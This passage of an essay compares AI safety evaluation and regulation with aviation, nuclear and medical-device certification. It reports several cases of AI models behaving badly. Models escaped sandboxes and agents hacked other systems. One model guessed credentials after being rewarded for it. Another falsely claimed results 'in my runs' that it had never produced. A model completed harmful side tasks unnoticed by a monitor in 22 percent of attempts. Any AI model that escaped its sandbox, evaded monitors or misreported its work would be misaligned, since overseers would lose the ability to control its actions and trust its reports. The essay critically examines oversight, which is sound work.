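Anthropic acknowledges that outside evaluators, not its own tests, caught several recent incidents. One of its partners noticed that Fable 5.1 had exploited a weakness to read files outside its sandbox, the closed environment it was supposed to work in. The partner then found that the previous model, Fable 5, had used the same exploit. Anthropic rates the incident low in severity, but it means that the older model's record was worse than it had seemed. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August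 2026), another outside inquiry, examines how OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test.

Anthropic treated such incidents as evidence against its own reasoning and raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from "very low" to "low", although it believed its arguments probably still supported "very low". By contrast, AECL and Grünenthal denied there was a problem when they received early reports of harm.

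Another test measured whether the model could run an online influence campaign. A version without its usual safeguards scored in the range that Anthropic associates with a higher tier of risk. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because scores had apparently reached the test's ceiling and the people the model tried to influence were simulated. Both objections may be right, but Anthropic knew the people were simulated before it ran the test, and if a high score could not count as a warning, a low score should not have counted as reassurance either.

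### Approving a model as a change from the last one

Boeing certified the 737 MAX as a derivative of an older airplane, and Anthropic assesses new models in a comparable way. It publishes a comprehensive risk report from time to time. For each release in between, it explains how the new model affects the claims in the latest report.

One of these claims is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to do harm unnoticed. Mythos 5.1 was the first model to do better on tests of this ability than Mythos Preview, which dates from April. In one test, without extended reasoning, it completed a harmful side task unnoticed by a monitoring system in 22 percent of attempts. Mythos Preview had reached 15 percent against an older monitor. Anthropic concluded that the new model was not significantly more able to undermine current oversight than Mythos Preview had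 been when released, partly because the monitor had improved. This comparison is sensible, but it makes the safety argument depend on monitors improving as fast as the models. Anthropic also admitted that its alignment evidence was somewhat weaker than for Mythos 5, because its staff had used the new model less.

The writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) raises a more general objection in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. He tentatively agrees that the next model's misalignment risk was low and thinks most such decisions turn out well. But he complains that Anthropic does not say what score on its biological tests would have triggered a higher threshold. He also doubts that judging each model as a modest improvement on the last will reveal a decisive change before it happens.

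An airliner's long service record is evidence that a derivative model is safe only where the two work alike. AI developers have less reason to assume that a new model works like the old one. Someone who repeated peralice's experiment with Fable 5.1 in September could have concluded that mentioning a test makes little difference, which would have been wrong for Fable 5.2 in November. Even the claim that a model is safer than its predecessor means only that it scored better on a set of tests somebody built, according to Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026).

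### Shared weaknesses, numbers and clean records

Anthropic uses Claude models to check other Claude models. One monitors agents at work, another helps interpret the internal activity of new models, and, as an experiment, Mythos 5 reviewed its successor's alignment assessment. If related models have the same blind spots, these checks can all fail together, as emergency pumps can when they share a valve. Anthropic measured one such weakness and found that Mythos 5.1 graded bad behavior slightly more leniently, by 0.1 points out of 10, when told that Claude was responsible. The difference is reassuringly small, but the test could not reveal a flaw that both the grader and the graded model fail to recognize.

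A safeguard can also introduce a weakness. When Fable 5.1's filters detect a cybersecurity request, an older model usually answers it instead. Testers hid malicious instructions in coding tasks and used an automated attacker trained on those same tasks. Without additional protections, the attacker succeeded in 57 percent of attempts, and every success came through the older model. Anthropic's extra detectors reduced the rate to 13 percent.

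An earlier version of the attacker had succeeded only 9 percent of the time against the same model in the same 40 scenarios. The success rate therefore depends on the attacker's skill as well as the model's resistance, and a developer that reported only the first result could have made the model look six times safer. For catastrophic risk, Anthropic uses words like "low" instead of precise figures. This is more honest than the early reactor study's narrow error bands, but people could eventually compare that study's core-melt figure with experience, and they can't do the same with a word like "low".

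Anthropic's monitoring of its own use of Mythos 5.1 found no long-running strategic deception. Months without a detected attempt are some evidence that few occurred. If a model could complete a harmful task unnoticed 22 percent of the time, and each attempt were independent, its chance of doing so five times in a row would be about 1 in 2,000. But attempts may not be independent, because the same model faces the same monitor each time, and a method that works once may keep working.

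Commercial pressure is hard to document, even when there is reason to suspect it. During training, some exercises accidentally rewarded Mythos 5.1 for guessing passwords and other credentials, and the model began doing this in other exercises too. Anthropic removed the faulty exercises from future training runs and released the model. It had grounds to release it, since the model cheated in training at or near the lowest rate of any recent model. An outsider cannot tell whether the cost of repeating the training influenced the decision.

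### Safety cases for AI and their critics

Since 2024, developers and researchers have adapted the safety case to advanced AI. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces much of this work to two papers, one by Clymer and colleagues and one by Buhl and colleagues. Anthropic and Google DeepMind refer to safety cases in their safety policies, and the UK AI Security Institute has published outlines of several. Some safety cases rest on the claim that a model cannot cause a particular harm, and others on the claim that safeguards would prevent the harm even if the model attempted it. Anthropic's risk report is structured much like a safety case, with numbered claims supporting an overall judgment.

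Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that a developer can complete such an argument for a general-purpose model. Hazards depend on where people use a system, which is why the FAA approves software only as part of a particular airplane. An AI developer doesn't know all the ways customers will use its model, so the customers would have to do much of the hazard analysis. Engineers also normally verify a system by understanding how it works in every circumstance, which is seldom possible for behavior a model has learned.

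They consider red teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behavior, a weak form of assurance. They compare correcting a model through further training to "the fox guarding the henhouse". They recommend placing unreliable components behind "guards", separate systems that engineers can verify more rigorously. They also complain that developers mostly adjust the model itself. That complaint is partly out of date, since Anthropic now surrounds its models with monitors and filters. But many of these guards are also trained models, so engineers cannot fully explain their behavior either.

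Feakins and colleagues support safety cases but think AI researchers use the term without following enough of the method. In their view, most AI safety cases argue that a finished model is safe because tests found nothing seriously wrong with it. An aircraft engine is safe because engineers reduced its hazards throughout development, and tests are only part of the evidence for that. An AI safety case should likewise begin before training, record each hazard and what the developer did about it, and continue until the developer retires the model. Otherwise it may become "paper safety", as the Nimrod's safety case did.

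They also want someone to take explicit responsibility for the remaining risk. They cite a training method that, according to OpenAI and the evaluator Apollo Research, reduced scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own aims, from over 10 percent to under 1 percent. A developer might then formally accept the remaining 1 percent. But if the model recognized some of the tests behind that figure, the developer would not know how much risk it was accepting.

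Other critics reject safety cases as a method. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argues that they have bad "epistemic effects" and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Bowen and colleagues object that a developer could present one compelling case and then stop testing. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence about risk, and that Britain's armed forces must keep reassessing equipment until they retire it. This is a fair defense of the method as its supporters intend it, but organizations don't always practice it that way.

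The AI researchers whom Feakins and colleagues criticize had anticipated part of the criticism. Clymer and colleagues wrote that their framework could be adapted to decisions about whether to continue training, and Hilton and colleagues asked how much current training rewards deception. Feakins and colleagues think these researchers did not develop the ideas. Anthropic's review of the exercises that rewarded credential guessing is a step toward what Feakins and colleagues recommend, though it led to changes only in later training runs.

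A harder problem is deciding how much risk to accept. British safety law generally requires an operator to keep reducing risk until the burden of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Feakins and colleagues suggest applying this principle to AI. They acknowledge that if a model could cause human extinction, the severity of the harm would appear to be infinite. But then no precaution would be too burdensome, and the principle would never allow a release. Someone has to decide what chance of catastrophe is tolerable, and a safety case can only provide evidence for that decision.

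### How AI differs from the older technologies

Three differences make AI harder to certify. Unlike an aircraft part or a medicine, an AI system may behave differently because it is being tested. Developers also replace models within months, whereas airlines have decades to find the faults in a basic design. Finally, researchers have no settled theory of how AI systems fail. After the Comet inquiry, engineers knew to measure the stress around openings and to test cabins that they had not already overloaded. Nobody can yet reliably predict which habits a model will learn from its training or where else those habits will appear, as the spread of credential guessing illustrates.

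Other differences make certification easier. De Havilland may have tested an unusually durable cabin, but copies of an AI model are identical, so a tester need not worry about having an atypical one. The copies still have to be run with the same settings. Gray Swan, which tests Claude models, found that it had mislabeled earlier results because a change in the default settings had turned on extended reasoning that was supposed to be off. Identical copies also share every fault, so a rare error can occur in thousands of places at once.

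Developers can test a model far more often than anyone could test a reactor. Anthropic's behavioral audit alone included about 4,100 investigations of Mythos 5.1, many with several conversations. In principle, a developer could run the three billion tests without a failure needed to support a claimed failure rate of one in a billion. At ten million tests a day this would take 300 days, by which time the developer would probably have replaced the model. The tests would also have to resemble real use so closely that the model could not distinguish the two.

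Researchers can also examine a model's internal activity. In one coding session, Mythos 5.1 wrote two strategies for a computer game and claimed that one had won "in my runs", although it had not run either. A tool that translates internal activity into words described the passage as fabricated. If investigators could detect false statements this way, they would have a check that no accident inquiry has had on human witnesses. But the tool's descriptions may be wrong, and Anthropic mainly applied it to transcripts that its monitoring had already flagged, so the results provide less evidence about problems in transcripts that looked normal.

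A developer can often withdraw a model quickly by switching off access to it. DePuy could stop selling its metal hip, but it could not undo the operations on 93,000 patients. Withdrawing a model is much less effective once people can run their own downloaded copies, and it cannot reverse harm already done. It also depends on someone noticing the problem in time.

### What the new laws require

By December 2026 several governments had begun to regulate the developers of the most advanced models. The American requirements in the table come from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) and, for the audits, from *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models* (2026) describes the European powers.

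| Law | Takes effect | Main provisions |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Published safety frameworks, incident reports within 15 days, protection for whistleblowers |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Published safety frameworks, incident reports within 72 hours, fines of up to $1 million for a first violation |
| Illinois's SB 315 | January 2027, with audits from 2028 | Annual independent audits of large developers |
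| European Union's AI Act | Enforcement powers since August 2026 | The European Commission can evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

None of these laws requires a developer to show an authority that a model is safe before releasing it, as American law has required for new drugs since 1938. The incident reports resemble those that medical device manufacturers must send the FDA. They can reveal a pattern that no single user would see, but only after something has gone wrong. They are less useful in a case like Boeing's silence about its test pilot's ten-second reaction, because that was a worrying test result, not an accident. Whistleblower protection could help in such a case if an employee understood what the result meant.

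Illinois will be the first American state to require audits of these developers. The audits' value will depend on what the auditors can see. QinetiQ, the independent adviser on the Nimrod's safety case, approved the work without reading the main reports, and Japan's nuclear regulator could not detect the manipulation at Hamaoka without the discarded simulations. An AI auditor would need to see abandoned tests and unfavorable results, and to choose some of the tests itself.

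The European Commission has the strongest power of this kind, because it can evaluate a model itself. Reuters reported on 4 December, citing Bloomberg, that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the law exempts research, including such tests. If they are right, regulators could have the least authority when a developer first learns that a model is dangerous.

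Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed going further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). Developers would have to assess risks, submit to outside testing and accept evaluators inside their companies, and the government could block dangerous training. He also suggested waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one. Resident evaluators could see unfavorable results a published report might omit, but the 737 MAX shows why they would need to answer to someone other than the developer.

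David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The suspicion is reasonable when a leading company proposes the rules for its own industry, although outside testing and a power to block training would also constrain Anthropic. Safety advocates had criticized Anthropic from the other side in October, after Politico published a draft bill the company had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web reported that the draft would have let the government block a model only by proving an imminent catastrophic risk in court. The government would have carried the burden of proof, as the EPA did when it tried to ban asbestos.

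Amodei's proposed wait would give evaluators more time, but it would not by itself change who has to prove what. METR had ten business days with Mythos 5.1, and a wait of 60 to 90 days would allow roughly four to six times as many.
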